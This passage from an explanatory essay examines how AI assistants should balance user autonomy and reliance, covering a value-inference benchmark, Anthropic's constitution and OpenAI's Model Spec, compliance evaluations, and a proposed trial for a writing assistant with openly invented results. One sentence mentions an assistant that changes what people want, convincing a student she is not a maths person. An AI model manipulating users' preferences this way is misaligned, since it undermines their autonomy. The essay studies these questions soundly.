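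The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A model reads up to 40 choices by one user, who might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model then predicts the user's choice between an agent that avoids harm but writes informally and one that is fair but writes formally. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%. Having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface features.

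The benchmark measures what a model assumes when the evidence fits both explanations equally well, so this result doesn't show that the models reasoned badly. More of the user's choices can't help, and the rate was about the same with 5 examples as with 40. Human participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value she preferred, so the benchmark has no comparable figure for people.

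Autonomy appears in the story about the doctors but isn't one of the 11 values in the tests, and the newest model tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The test design is therefore more useful here than the 30% figure. A designer could apply it to a woman whose long texts have all been letters to her family, which she wrote herself, and whose short texts have all been business emails, which she had a program write. She now has to write a two-line birthday card and a long insurance claim. If an assistant offers to write the card and leaves her the claim, it has wrongly inferred that she decides what to write herself by length rather than by whether the text is personal.

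### What developers say their models should do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". It notes that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but that the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. It also says that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their long-term well-being without being paternalistic. It mostly leaves Claude to judge how to balance these.

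The general principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) start from what the user asks for. OpenAI wants to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and says it won't allow anyone to use its models to undermine human autonomy. It makes as many rules as it can into defaults that users can override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats OpenAI's commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

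The two approaches could give different answers for the algebra student. Suppose she first asks for only hints, then demands the full solution twenty minutes later. The Spec's rule for conflicting instructions is that a user's later message replaces an earlier one, which favours giving her the solution. Under the constitution, her wish to learn is a reason to hesitate, but her right to decide for herself is a reason to give in. In practice, both models might remind her of what she said and then do as she asks.

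It is hard to tell whether models follow these rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the text-only parts of the Spec. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the test has fewer than three prompts per rule, and the results don't include a separate score for reliance or autonomy. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so it may have graded its own answers too leniently.

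The disempowerment study is the nearest thing to evidence about Claude, but its conversations date from the month before Anthropic published the constitution. It also can't show which users would, on reflection, have endorsed their reliance on Claude. The learning tests in HumanAgencyBench match the constitution's example better, because the student has said what she wants. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 62.0% on them and GPT-5 scored 42.9%, but both models are older than the documents. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds "significant gaps" in what outsiders know about whether models follow their developers' rules.

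### A trial for a writing assistant

A company could run its own trial to find out how much help its writing assistant should offer. Before people start, the company should ask whether they want to choose the content themselves, the wording, both or neither for each kind of text, and whether they expect to write such texts without help in future. Without these answers, the company couldn't detect an assistant that changes what people want, like the homework program that convinces a student she isn't a maths person.

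For each passage, the program should log who chose the content, who worded it, and whether the person asked for help or the program offered it. It should also log whether she then kept the passage, edited it, replaced it or asked questions about it. Questions can suggest that she is learning, as they seemed to for the programmers who had a chatbot. The program should also log requests for more help, changes of setting and abandoned texts. The company doesn't need to store the texts themselves.

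As soon as someone finishes, the program can ask whether she chose as much of the content as she wanted and whether she wrote as much of it as she wanted. She can answer "less", "about right" or "more" to each. The company should look at the share of people who give each answer rather than the average, because if 20% did too little and 20% did too much, the average would be the same as if everyone had answered "about right".

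Three or four weeks later, evaluators should repeat both questions and ask users whether they would want the same help again. The follow-up must include people who have stopped using the assistant, since they may have disliked it most. Those who said they would need to write without help should also write a short text alone.

The trial needs at least three randomly assigned groups: one writes without AI, one starts with AI suggestions and one starts with a full AI draft. The two AI groups should have the same buttons, so that only the starting point differs. If most people stick with whatever they were given, as they did with the robot arm's dial, the company can't treat their settings as preferences. A fourth group could try both AI versions and then choose one. Before choosing, they should read and rate a finished draft, which helps to separate distrust of the AI's writing from a wish to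 do the writing themselves.

| Where to look | Signs of too much help | Signs of too little help |
|---|---|---|
| The log | People replace passages they had rated as good | People ask for the whole text at once, or give up |
| Straight afterwards | They did less than they wanted | They did more than they wanted |
| Weeks later | They regret handing over the work, or write worse alone when they had wanted to improve | They have moved to a program that does more |
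| Other groups | Those who started with suggestions are more satisfied weeks later | Those who started with a full draft are more satisfied weeks later |

No single sign is enough, because people also replace passages that contain mistakes and give up on texts they no longer need. Detecting small differences also takes many people. The company would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15% in the share who did less than they wanted.

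Suppose the trial produced these results, which are invented:

| | Suggestions first | Full draft first |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up straight afterwards | 78% | 85% |
| Did less than they wanted, asked weeks later | 10% | 30% |
| Did more than they wanted, asked weeks later | 18% | 5% |

The company would start with a full draft if it went by ratings, but with suggestions if it went by how many people got the wrong amount of help (28% with suggestions, 35% with full drafts). But the two mistakes may not be equally bad. In the anniversary toast example, someone lost 1.8 if the program took over work she wanted and 3 if it left her with work she didn't want. With those figures, the average loss is almost the same, 0.72 with suggestions and 0.69 with full drafts. If people who want a finished text press a button early on to get one, and so lose only 0.3, the average loss with suggestions falls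 to about 0.23. The company's choice would then depend mainly on whether people notice the button.
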